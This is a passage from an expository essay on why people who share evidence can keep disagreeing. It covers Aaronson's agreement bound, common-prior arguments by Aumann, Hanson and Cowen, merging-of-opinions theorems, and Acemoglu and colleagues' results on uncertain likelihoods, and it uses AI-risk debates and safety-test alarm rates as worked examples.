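Aaronson asks how many messages two people with a common prior must exchange before their probabilities are within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ calculated from that prior. If they take turns announcing their current probabilities, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points of each other with a probability of at least 75%. Aaronson remarks that the world would be remarkably different if any two people could agree this closely about future sea levels after an hour's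 conversation.

The proof tracks the average of each person's squared posterior over all the states in the prior. This average rises as people learn, because their posteriors spread out towards 0 and 1. As long as there is a probability of at least δ that the two people's posteriors differ by more than ε, each message leaves the listener's average more than δε² above the speaker's. The average cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

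The long disagreements that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct are compatible with this bound, but the people in them must have thought them unlikely beforehand. Under a common prior, the probability of being more than 25 points apart after every one of 1,000 messages is at most 16/1,000, or 1.6%.

Aaronson points out another odd consequence. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, because she should expect whatever else he knows to move it above 90% as much as below. People rarely expect that when they argue. Aaronson concludes that the common prior is the assumption to give up.

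His bound limits the number of messages but not the effort of interpreting them. He shows that people with limited computing power could imitate the ideal conversation, but the work grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that equals 262,144 for the 64-message standard. He admits that this is not practical.

Newer protocols rest on weaker assumptions about the participants. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) replaces full Bayesian rationality with forms of calibration. Roughly, a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. On most days, agents who satisfy a strong version of this condition soon agree, and the amount of communication does not depend on the size of their data. This is useful for predicting weather or sales, where outcomes arrive daily, but much less useful for people arguing about a catastrophe that can happen only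 once. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defines approximate agreement for many agents and many tasks without requiring a common prior, and treats Aaronson's version as a special case.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best, instead of their probabilities. They may need to exchange arbitrarily many bits to agree, even on problems that a better protocol could solve with few. The benefit of agreeing also shrinks exponentially as the problem requires more communication. This doesn't contradict Aaronson, whose agents only have to bring their probabilities close together, but it means that agreeing on an action can take much longer and make poor use of what everyone knows.

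### Doubting the other person

Long public disagreement is very unlikely under a common prior, but Lederman argues that it does not show that the parties have different priors. People with the same prior can still disagree if it is not common knowledge between them that they share it. They can also disagree if they lack common knowledge about how they update, or about whether what they have learned is true.

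In one example, Evens and Odds want to know whether a fair die has landed on an even number. Evens learns whether the result is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, so she always says the probability is 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. The die has landed on 1, so he says 1/3. Evens could ordinarily infer that the number is low, since he would have said 2/3 for a high one. But Lederman supposes that if the die had landed on 4–6, Odds would have had a different prior, on which a 5 was four times as likely as any other number. He would then have said 2/6, which is also 1/3. Evens therefore learns nothing from his announcement, and it is common knowledge that she says 1/2 and he says 1/3.

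Lederman concedes that examples like this feel artificial. They also produce much disagreement only when there is a lot of doubt. Evens's 1/2 is the correct average over the whole die, and Odds's 1/3 is correct for the low half, so only the high half can account for the gap. The gap therefore cannot exceed the probability that Odds has the strange prior, which is 50% here. If that probability were 5%, the gap could be at most 5 percentage points.

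In his example about false beliefs, which is closer to ordinary life, one person is certain of something and is right. The other thinks she would be just as certain if she were wrong, so her certainty gives him no reason to change his mind.

### Evidence that is hard to put into words

Two debaters who have read the same papers and heard the same arguments still have different evidence, though people often say it is the same. Each has years of experience that the other has not had, and they cannot pool all of it because, as Aaronson observes, they "do not have their entire lives to talk to each other".

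A researcher who has trained AI models for ten years, for example, has seen thousands of experiments fail and forgotten most of them, but she still has a sense of how often a promising fix works. She can tell an opponent her estimate, but she can't list the cases behind it. Her opponent can't tell how many cases there were, or how many he has already taken into account because he saw the same experiments.

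Intuitions about code raise a similar problem. Suppose an engineer reads a program and feels uneasy about it but can't say why. She and a colleague both start with a 10% probability that the program has a serious flaw. Some engineers are discerning, and feel uneasy about 60% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones. Others feel uneasy about 35% of programs, whether flawed or not. The colleague thinks the engineer is equally likely to be either kind. She is discerning, and knows it from experience.

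For her, the unease has a likelihood ratio of 60/10 = 6, which takes her odds from 1:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40%. If the colleague hears only that she is uneasy, he must average over the two kinds of engineer. He expects her to be uneasy with 47.5% of flawed programs and 22.5% of sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which raises his probability to 19%.

She might also tell him that her probability is 40%. If he thinks engineers know whether they are discerning, he will move to 40% too, because an undiscerning engineer would have stayed at 10%. Her number would then give him evidence that she could not put into words. But if he thinks undiscerning engineers are just as convinced of their own gift, he would expect them to say 40% too, so he learns nothing more from the number. He stays at 19% and she stays at 40%, even though they have read the same program and want the same outcome,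 and she has told him everything she can.

She might defend her intuition by recalling the flaws it has helped her find. But she may remember those better than the false alarms, and her colleague can't check. Debates about AI have the same difficulty. One person may remember warnings about new technologies that came to nothing, while another remembers experts who were surprised by how fast AI improved. They have different samples of past forecasts in mind, even if they have read the same papers on AI risk.

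A written log would help the engineer. If it showed that she had noted unease about 60 of 100 flawed programs and 10 of 100 sound ones, her colleague could work out the likelihood ratio himself. Someone with a strong intuition about whether AI will cause a catastrophe cannot produce a log like that. They can show how their forecasts of smaller events turned out, but the other side still has to judge whether skill at those forecasts carries over to predicting a catastrophe.

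## Different priors and the effect of shared evidence

A colleague who could check the engineer's log would update on her unease by the same factor as she does. But if he had started from a different prior, he would still end up with a different probability.

Suppose Paula gives a 20% probability to the claim that a new technology will cause a catastrophe, and Oscar gives it 0.1%. If they then see the same evidence and use the same likelihoods, Paula's odds will stay about 250 times as high as Oscar's, whatever they observe.

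### The constant odds ratio

Let *a* be Paula's prior odds, *b* Oscar's prior odds and *L* the likelihood ratio of some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule takes Paula to *a* × *L* and Oscar to *b* × *L*. Dividing one by the other, *L* cancels:

(*a* × *L*) / (*b* × *L*) = *a* / *b*

The next piece of evidence multiplies both odds by its own likelihood ratio, which cancels too. Paula starts at 1:4 and Oscar at 1:999, so the ratio of their odds is 999/4, or about 250, and it never changes. Their probabilities behave quite differently:

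| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Paula | Oscar | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 | 0.25% | 0.001% | 0.25 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 10 | 71% | 1% | 70 |
| 100 | 96% | 9% | 87 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 91% | 9 |

A likelihood ratio of 100 is strong evidence. Two independent failures of the engineer's safety test, with a ratio of 11 each, would give a combined ratio of 121. Evidence with a ratio of 100 multiplies both Paula's and Oscar's odds by 100, yet the gap between their probabilities grows from 20 points to 87. Oscar's probability rises about ninetyfold and Paula's not quite fivefold, so the wider gap doesn't mean that Oscar ignored the evidence. His probability can still rise much further, while hers is already close to 1.

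The widest gap that shared evidence can open between two people's probabilities is (√*r* − 1)/(√*r* + 1), where *r* is the ratio of their odds. For Paula and Oscar that is 88 points, which they reach at a likelihood ratio of about 63. The engineer and the colleague started less than one point apart, at 1% and 0.1%, but the right evidence could put them 52 points apart.

Any likelihood ratio between 1 and about 4,000 leaves Paula and Oscar further apart than they began. A ratio of about 100,000, or seventeen independent observations that each double the odds, would bring them within one percentage point of each other, with both nearly certain of the catastrophe. Much weaker evidence would bring them that close if it counted against the catastrophe. Paula would still think the catastrophe about 250 times as likely as Oscar would, though, and if it is bad enough, that ratio may matter more than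 the quarter of a point between them.

Telling each other their probabilities doesn't bring Paula and Oscar closer to agreement. Cowen and Hanson (2004) note in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people in the standard model know each other's priors and can foresee their disagreements. Paula can work out that Oscar will assign a probability of 9% after seeing the evidence, so she learns nothing when he tells her.

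### The case for a common prior

Oscar's 0.1% is a prior only relative to the evidence he is about to see. It may itself be a posterior based on years of experience that Paula has not had, in which case even a strict defender of common priors could call both of them rational. The priors that philosophers and economists argue about are the probabilities people would have before they had learned anything.

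The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people would all have the same priors. According to Aumann, Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Economists now often call the common prior assumption the Harsanyi doctrine.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, asks why economists let each person have his own tastes but not his own probabilities. He answers that people try to form unbiased probabilities, ask experts for them, and criticise one another for wishful thinking, whereas nobody can have an unbiased taste.

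He suggests stating the assumption as a rule that rational, risk-averse people never bet against each other if they have the same information and their rationality is common knowledge. Paula and Oscar would break this rule. Suppose Oscar writes a ticket that pays £1 if the catastrophe happens, and a broker buys it from him for 1p and sells it to Paula for 15p. Oscar thinks the ticket will cost him a tenth of a penny on average, and Paula thinks it is worth 20p, so both are pleased. But whatever happens, the broker makes 14p and Paula and Oscar together lose 14p.

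Cowen and Hanson mention one such argument, that a group can rule out bets that are certain to lose it money only if all its members offer the same odds. This is weaker than the usual argument against incoherent probabilities, in which one person accepts bets that together are certain to lose. Paula and Oscar are certain to lose only when their money is counted together, and they have no obligation to manage it that way.

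The philosopher Roger White makes a different argument in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose a juror learns that the evidence would allow a rational person to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could then skip the trial and take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random, since either would be rational. That seems absurd, so White concludes that a body of evidence does not permit both beliefs.

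Permissivists, who think the same evidence can sometimes make more than one verdict rational, can reply that the juror has her own standards for weighing evidence and thinks they tend to lead to the truth, but doesn't think the same of the pill. White's side will then ask why she trusts her standards more than those of an equally rational juror who would reach the other verdict.

### Hanson's argument from the origin of priors

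Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, treats the origins of priors mathematically. If someone learned that an experiment on her brain had convinced her that fleas sing, she would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson thinks people should examine their priors in the same way, by asking what process produced them and whether it had anything to do with the truth.

He represents a person's beliefs about that process by a *pre-prior*, a probability distribution over both the state of the world and the priors that each person might have received. His *pre-rationality condition* is that her actual prior must equal her pre-prior updated on the fact that everyone received the priors they did:

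*q*ᵢ(E | *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) = *p*ᵢ(E)

Here *q*ᵢ is person *i*'s pre-prior, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the priors that people received, and E is any event.

Suppose Paula thinks that she and Oscar were equally likely to have had each other's priors. Her pre-prior must give a 20% probability of danger conditional on the actual assignment of priors. Conditional on the swapped assignment, it must give 0.1%, because she would then have had Oscar's prior. If the assignment had nothing to do with whether the technology is dangerous, learning it could not change the probability of danger, and the two probabilities would be equal. So Paula must believe that the assignment of priors is connected to whether the technology is dangerous.

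By Bayes' rule, she must think that if the technology is dangerous, there was a 99.5% chance that she would be the one to receive the 20% prior, and that if it is harmless, the chance was only 44%. Oscar must believe the same about himself, that if the technology is dangerous, he would almost certainly have been the one to receive the 20% prior.

Ordinary science supports neither of them. Hanson considers a gene for optimism. Under Mendel's rules, two sisters are equally likely to inherit it, and neither is more likely to get it in a world where optimism is justified. Children who pick up attitudes from the adults around them don't seem to have special access to the truth either. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a post on LessWrong, gives a starker case, in which a drunk programmer set an AI's "optimism" parameter somewhere between −100 and +100. Once the AI learns this, it is hard to see why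 it should keep trusting the setting.

Hanson has shown that people who satisfy his condition but keep different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. He has not proved that everyone must have the same prior. One can also reject the condition, because nobody ever held a pre-prior, as Hanson acknowledges by calling these beliefs counterfactual, and because any judgement about whether a process was likely to produce accurate priors already depends on some prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, another LessWrong post, calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful thought. The argument has received little attention. Hanson reported in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that his paper had 17 citations twelve years after publication.

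The argument is most persuasive when applied to temperament. If Paula knows that gloominess runs in her family, she has a reason to discount her gloom. But neither she nor Oscar can say how much of the difference between 20% and 0.1% comes from temperament and how much from things only one of them has seen.

### Objections to the common prior

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, uses Aumann's theorem to argue against its assumption of common priors. If people had common priors, they could not publicly disagree about anything. People who seem rational do so all the time, so a theory that assumes common priors will fail to explain important features of the world. This is a good reason for an economist to drop the assumption when describing markets, but a weaker reason to think that differing priors are rational, since people may fall short of rationality when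 they disagree.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that it is unclear what a common prior would be. If the prior is a mathematical device for representing people's current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, then the earlier stage at which everyone supposedly had the same probabilities is meaningless, since it never occurred. Gul calls the other reading, that there really was a prior stage, "distinctively non-Bayesian". Aumann himself says that the common prior is the only element of his model that does not follow automatically from the Bayesian approach. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, agrees with much of Gul's objection and considers Aumann's defence "purely formal".

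Defenders have two replies. According to Hanson's summary, Aumann answered Gul in 1998 by deriving common priors from common knowledge of rationality, but the derivation depends on Harsanyi's claim and will not persuade anyone who rejects that claim. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, address the objection about meaning more directly by characterising versions of the assumption for situations with no earlier stage. Aumann's betting rule has the same advantage, because one can ask whether two people would bet against each other today without imagining them before they knew anything.

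Even if the assumption is meaningful, it can be very hard to check. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995) proves that if people have different priors but agree on which states are possible, then for any finite number of levels, there is a model with a common prior in which they have the same beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs, about each other's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on up to that level. So no finite questionnaire could establish from such beliefs alone that Paula and Oscar have different ultimate priors. This result doesn't undermine Aumann's theorem, because common knowledge involves every level at once.

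Aumann also defends the common prior for a practical reason, which is that he thinks theories of rational behaviour predict very little without it. He describes a zero-sum game in which players with different priors can each expect to win three units. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the general claim that "anything can happen" once people have different priors. The case of Paula and Oscar illustrates the objection. As long as they use the same likelihoods, anyone who knows their priors and Paula's current probability can calculate Oscar's exactly.

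Some permissivists explain differing priors by attitudes to *epistemic risk*, the risk of being badly wrong. With no evidence, a cautious person may choose probabilities near the middle so that she is never very wrong, while a bolder one accepts a chance of being far off in return for a chance of being nearly right. Both then update correctly, and for most bodies of evidence they end up with different posteriors. Of all the arguments about priors, this one comes closest to tracing them to values, but the value is a preference about the accuracy of one's own beliefs. Two people who differ over it may feel the same about catastrophes and false alarms.

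### Cowen and Hanson's charge of dishonesty

Without having to decide which priors are rational, Cowen and Hanson ask whether people who disagree meet the standards of rationality they apply to others. They call a disagreement *dishonest* if it arises mainly because the parties fail to meet those standards. They don't mean that the parties are lying, since most people in an argument sincerely believe most of what they say.

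They argue that nobody could be born with an opinion on every topic people disagree about, since there are more such topics than bits of information in human DNA. But people could be born believing that they reason better than others, and that one belief could produce disagreement on any topic. A person's first opinion on a subject depends partly on accidents, such as her mood or how someone first described the subject to her. If two people each think they are better than the other at resisting such accidents, each will keep their first opinion.

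They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. They add that clever people seem to disagree as much as anyone else, and that people who learn about Aumann's theorem keep disagreeing.

Suppose John's prior favours his own reasoning over Mary's, and he admits that it would have favoured hers if he had been Mary. Cowen and Hanson object that John's eyesight or education may affect how likely he is to be right, but the fact that he is the one called "I" cannot. People seem to recognise this when they assess others. They complain when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or when a manager assigns himself the important sales presentation. Yet in their own disagreements, they favour themselves in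 the same way.

Cowen and Hanson present their conclusion as tentative, and the evidence for it is loose. They describe their list of facts about disagreement as "stylized" and accept that some may be wrong. Surveys in which professors overrate themselves don't show how much of any particular disagreement comes from self-regard. If their priors came from temperament or different experience, Paula and Oscar could differ by a factor of 250 even if each considered the other the better reasoner.

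If the charge is right, people's wish to think well of themselves influences their beliefs. Cowen and Hanson point out that the resulting confidence can be useful, since a salesman who believes in his product sells more of it and a scientist with unreasonable hopes for a project may work harder at it. This is motivated reasoning, so the disagreement it causes does not count as disagreement *without differing values*, even if both sides want the same things for the world.

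### Theorems on the merging of opinions

The ratio of Paula's odds to Oscar's never changes, but their probabilities can still converge, because both approach 100% if evidence for a claim keeps accumulating. According to Aumann, the statistician Leonard Savage often pointed out that all "reasonable" priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations.

Suppose Paula and Oscar are arguing about a coin instead of a catastrophe. Both know it lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Paula gives the first possibility a probability of 20%, and Oscar gives it 0.1%. Each head multiplies their odds on it by 60/40, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, there are 20 more heads than tails, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Paula now gives the first possibility 99.9%, and Oscar gives it 77%. After 150 tosses with 90 heads, their probabilities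 differ by about half a percentage point.

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result. It covers people who are considering more complicated possibilities than two coins, and who may expect all sorts of patterns in the data. According to the summary in *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), if two Bayesians have non-dogmatic priors and observe the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence, their probabilities for future events will converge.

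The precise term for "non-dogmatic" is *absolute continuity*. One person's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to another's if the first person gives zero probability to every event that the second does. When this holds in both directions, the two people agree on which events have probability zero, however much they differ about the rest. Blackwell and Dubins showed that each of them is then certain, before seeing any data, that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events still to be observed, will shrink towards zero.

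The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If Oscar's prior for the coin had been a thousand times smaller, he and Paula would have needed about 85 more tosses to come equally close, and if it had been a million times smaller, about 170 more. So two people who meet the theorem's conditions may still be almost 100 points apart after any given number of tosses, however large.

When opinions merge, people come to expect the same observations, but they may still disagree about what explains them. Suppose Paula thinks that the coin's bias came from the mint, and Oscar thinks that it came from wear. If both theories predict the same tosses, every toss has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the tosses never bring Paula and Oscar closer to agreeing about the cause, even though they soon agree about the next toss. Opinions can also fail to merge when people are unsure what likelihoods to use.

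### When priors exclude different possibilities

Without absolute continuity, even endless shared evidence can make people disagree more. Suppose another coin lands heads 60% of the time. Vera thinks it equally likely that the coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time. Walter thinks there is an 87.5% probability that it lands heads 50% of the time and a 12.5% probability that it does so 90% of the time, and he has ruled out every other rate. They start out agreeing that the first toss has a 55% probability of landing heads.

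As the tosses accumulate, Vera becomes convinced that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Walter soon rules out the 90% coin and becomes convinced that the coin is fair. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss settle permanently at 60% and 50%. They disagree far more about the long run. Vera's probability that heads will make up 60% of all tosses climbs from 50% towards 100%, while Walter's stays at 0, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero.

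Walter never sees a result he considers impossible, because a fair coin can produce any finite sequence of heads and tails. The two priors differ on what is possible only when the sequence is infinite. If the coin had been fair, Vera and Walter would both have ended up expecting heads half the time.

In 2021, the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart rejected the view that rational agents who acquire the same evidence will resolve their disagreements. They call this view the "optimistic thesis", according to Freeborn and colleagues. Nielsen and Stewart show that agents who share a finite amount of evidence can still disagree, and can even move further apart. Without absolute continuity, the same can happen with an infinite stream of evidence.

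If Walter had given a probability of just 1% to the coin landing heads 60% of the time, he would typically have needed roughly 220 tosses to think this as likely as a fair coin, and he would eventually have agreed with Vera. In general, the theorem applies if one person's prior is right and the other person gave some positive probability to that whole prior being right.

However, people cannot reserve probability for ideas that have not occurred to them, and most conceivable priors do not overlap at all. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) describes two people whose priors are drawn at random and who see the same endless sequence of zeros and ones. Under a very broad definition of "at random", the chance that they will ever come to agree about the next digit is zero. Almost surely, each will be certain that the sequence belongs to a set that the other considers impossible.

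People belong to one species and learn from many of the same teachers, so their priors should overlap far more than priors drawn at random from all the mathematically possible ones. But the 1997 paper does show that absolute continuity is a substantial restriction on beliefs. Anyone who assumes it has to justify it by what people are actually like, rather than treat it as a harmless part of being rational.

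### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Paula and Oscar both give the catastrophe a positive probability, so neither has ruled it out the way Walter ruled out Vera's coin. But they can't narrow their disagreement by running repeated trials, as they could by tossing a coin 150 times.

Paula and Oscar can wait to see whether the catastrophe happens, but they learn very little while it doesn't. Suppose the claim is that it will happen within a hundred years and, if the claim is true, is equally likely to happen in any decade. Ten years without the catastrophe then have a likelihood of 90% if the claim is true and 100% if it is false, a ratio of 0.9. Paula's probability for the claim falls from 20% to 18%, and Oscar's from 0.1% to 0.09%. After fifty years without the catastrophe, Paula's is still 11%. If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody would be left to update after it happened.

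Extinction is a future event, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers it, but only in the limit of infinite data. People deciding whether to restrict a technology this decade have to decide with finite data.

Smaller events are more common, so Paula and Oscar could follow safety tests, accidents and the record of past forecasts. With enough of this evidence, their expectations about the next test or accident might well converge. But they would still be a factor of 250 apart on extinction if they agreed on how strongly each result counted for or against it.

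Indirect evidence of this kind can also raise their probabilities only so far. Suppose Paula and Oscar agree that even if the technology is safe, there is a 1% chance of seeing a record as alarming as the one they have. The likelihood of that record if the technology is dangerous can't exceed 100%, so its likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. However long the record gets, it can raise Paula's probability to at most 96% and Oscar's to at most 9%.

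## Different models of what the evidence means

Paula and Oscar used the same likelihoods, so they would have agreed if they had started from the same prior. The engineer and the tester started from the same prior for danger, but they disagreed after a single test result because they used different likelihoods. Even unlimited testing might not have ended their disagreement.

### An alarm that sounds in 80% of tests

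Suppose Grace and Henry both think there is a 50% chance that a certain class of AI systems is dangerous. A laboratory runs an automated safety test on these systems millions of times, and everyone accepts its finding that the test raises an alarm in 80% of the runs.

Grace thinks the test responds mainly to danger. Before testing began, she put the chance of an 80% alarm rate at 90% if the systems were dangerous and 10% if they were safe. Henry thinks the alarm rate depends mostly on how the designers built the test, so he put those chances at 50% and 45%.

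| | Grace | Henry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior for danger | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of an 80% rate if dangerous | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of an 80% rate if safe | 10% | 45% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.1 |
| Posterior for danger | 90% | 53% |

More runs can't bring Grace and Henry closer to agreement. Both already know the rate, so each gives the next run an 80% chance of setting off the alarm, whether the systems are dangerous or safe. The likelihood ratio of that run is therefore 1. More flips of the coin brought Paula and Oscar closer because they agreed on how often it would land heads under each hypothesis, whereas Grace and Henry disagree about how often a dangerous class of systems would set off the alarm.

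They need a different kind of evidence. If the laboratory ran the same test on systems that both accept as harmless, and the alarm sounded in 80% of those runs too, Grace would have reason to move her likelihoods toward Henry's. If the alarm hardly ever sounded, Henry would have reason to move his toward hers. But for a new kind of system, there may be no similar system that both accept as harmless.

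*Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) models people learning in a network, where each person has a belief about the hypotheses and a separate likelihood model, or "interpretation", of the signals. Simpler models assume that everyone knows the correct likelihoods from the start. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) objects that it is unclear how people came to know them. It adds that people who consider only one set of likelihoods possible will never abandon it, however much evidence there is against it.

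### Uncertainty about the likelihoods

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, work out what happens when people are unsure of the likelihoods. In the simplest version of their model, the world is in one of two states, and two people watch the same endless series of two-valued signals. We can call the states "dangerous" and "safe" and the signals "alarm" and "no alarm".

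In what the economists call the standard model, each person is certain how often the alarm sounds in each state. In their own model, each person has one probability distribution over the possible alarm rates if the systems are dangerous and another if they are safe. They assume *full support*, which means that both distributions have a positive density at every rate from 0 to 100%, so nobody rules out any rate in either state. (The density at a rate measures how much of a person's probability lies close to it.)

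Suppose the alarm rate settles at ρ, and let f(ρ | dangerous) and f(ρ | safe) be one person's densities at that rate. That person's odds of danger then approach

prior odds × f(ρ | dangerous) / f(ρ | safe)

This is Bayes' rule applied to the whole record as a single observation, the long-run rate. Grace's 9 and Henry's 1.1 played the same role in the simpler example.

Both densities are positive and finite, so their ratio is never zero or infinite, and nobody becomes certain. Differences in priors also remain. Suppose two people consider only alarm rates of 70% and 30% possible, and agree that the higher rate has a probability of 90% if the systems are dangerous and 10% if they are safe. One starts with a probability of 1/3 that the systems are dangerous, and the other with 2/3. If they learn that the rate is 70%, they move to 82% and 95%, and further observation of the alarms doesn't change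 those probabilities.

They can work this out before the first test. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, calls this "agreement to eventually disagree". It does not contradict Aumann's theorem because, although the two people's posteriors become common knowledge, they never had a common prior.

Ruling out far-fetched possibilities has strange results, even though full support may seem to take them too seriously. Suppose someone is certain that the alarm rate is 75% if the systems are dangerous and 25% if they are safe. After 100,000 runs the observed rate is 60%, which would be extremely unlikely if either figure were right. Because 60% is closer to 75%, she becomes practically certain that the systems are dangerous. Like Walter with his coin, she never comes to expect the true rate, and she attributes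 the shortfall from 75% to chance.

Acemoglu and colleagues give two examples of people behaving more sensibly. These people can doubt a signal, so more of it does not always make them more confident. In the first, a university president deciding on a promotion is told by the head of department that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Five articles there would impress her more than three, but if the candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had been told about the journal. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites in a country might look like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue everywhere would suggest that something was wrong with the measurements.

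### When a little uncertainty is enough

Acemoglu and colleagues show that even a little uncertainty about the likelihoods can cause a great deal of lasting disagreement.

Suppose Grace and Henry now agree almost completely about the test. Grace is 99% sure that the alarm rate will be within half a percentage point of 74% if the systems are dangerous, and of 26% if they are safe. Henry is equally sure that it will be within half a point of 76% or 24%, respectively. Each gives the remaining 1% to the possibility that the test is uninformative, with every alarm rate equally likely whether the systems are dangerous or safe. Both start with a 50% probability that the systems are dangerous.

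The rate settles at 74%. Grace expected exactly this from dangerous systems, so her density ratio is about 9,900 and she ends up more than 99.9% confident that the system is dangerous. Henry didn't expect a rate within a point of 74%, so he concludes that the test is uninformative and goes back to 50%. If the rate had been 76%, Henry would have become almost certain and Grace would have gone back to 50%.

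Before the testing starts, each is therefore about 99% sure of learning the truth, and about 99% sure that the other will learn nothing. Each becomes even surer that they will end up disagreeing as the reserved 1% falls towards zero, even if the expected rates move closer together, as long as the two narrow ranges don't overlap. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there are models like this close to every standard model, including standard models in which both people have the same likelihoods.

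This happens because someone who has seen a surprising rate must rely on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. Henry gave almost no probability to a rate of 74%. To draw a conclusion from it, he also needed to know whether that rate would have been even less likely if the systems were safe, and he had no view on that.

Henry would take a long time to reach this point. After 100 runs with 74 alarms, he and Grace would both be more than 99% sure of danger, because 100 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 74% from one of 76%. They would typically keep agreeing for roughly 12,000 runs, until Henry had seen enough to reject 76%.

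Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of near-agreement can last arbitrarily long if the uncertainty is small enough. In one of their illustrations, two people start with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and each allows a 0.1% chance that the signal is uninformative. The expected gap between them shrinks at first, starts to grow rapidly after about 30 observations, and eventually approaches 5/9, or about 56 percentage points. People whose views have converged may therefore diverge again once they have enough evidence to notice finer details.

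Expecting the other person to learn nothing also changes what people do. Suppose an asset will pay £1 if some claim is true. A buyer gives the claim a probability of 2/3 and the owner gives it 1/3, so the owner will sell for 33p. In the standard model the buyer buys at once, for an expected profit of 33p. With slight uncertainty of the kind Grace and Henry have, he waits for the data. He thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the data will convince him the asset pays while the owner remains willing to sell for 33p, so waiting gives him an expected profit of 44p.

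Grace and Henry's example is extreme because their ranges have sharp edges. A rate of 74.4% would convince Grace completely, while 74.6% would not change her view at all. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider people who never treat a higher alarm rate as evidence against danger. Slight uncertainty can still leave such people far apart, but they are no longer both almost certain beforehand that it will.

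### Thick and thin tails

With smoother distributions, the result depends on their *tails*, meaning how quickly the density falls as one moves away from the expected rate.

Suppose Grace expects an alarm rate of 90% if the systems are dangerous and 10% if they are safe, while Henry expects 60% and 40%. Both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the systems are dangerous, and the observed rate settles at 90%. Grace becomes almost certain that they are dangerous. Henry's prediction was too low by 30 percentage points if the systems are dangerous, and by 50 points if they are safe.

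If Henry's distributions have thick tails, with a density that falls as the square of the distance, his density ratio is 50²/30², or about 2.8. He ends at 74%, about 26 points below Grace. Being ten times as sure of his expected rates would have lowered both densities but left their ratio at 2.8.

If Henry's distributions follow the normal curve, which has thin tails, his conclusion depends on how sure he was of his expected rates. With a standard deviation of 20 points, his ratio is about 7 and he ends at 88%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is nearly 3,000 and he ends at 99.97%. The surer he was, the less probable an error of 50 points is relative to one of 30, so the disagreement vanishes as his uncertainty approaches zero.

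People who doubt their own models tend to use distributions with thick tails. A forecaster who knows how widely her errors are spread may reasonably use a normal curve, but uncertainty about the spread makes the tails thicker. Nobody has a long record of tests on AI systems that turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, so thin tails would be hard to justify for the alarm rate of such systems. Thick tails cause little disagreement, though, if people expect similar rates. If Henry had expected 85% and 15%, he would have ended within half a point of Grace.

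This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because Grace and Henry come to expect the same rate of future alarms. They still disagree about whether the systems are dangerous. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the debate over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People wanted to know whether the weapons existed, and agreeing on how often the news would report them would not have settled that.

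### Judging a claim and its source together

The same economists suggest that people who believed Iraq had the weapons thought contrary reports from inspectors and journalists were biased. Anyone who is unsure whether a source is reliable should learn about the source from what it reports, and people with different priors will draw different conclusions about it, so this reaction isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith.

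Suppose an institute reports that a certain chemical is harmful. Mei's prior that the chemical was harmful was 10%, and Jonas's was 60%. Both thought the institute had an 80% chance of being reliable. A reliable institute reports harm exactly when the chemical is harmful, while an unreliable one reports harm half the time regardless.

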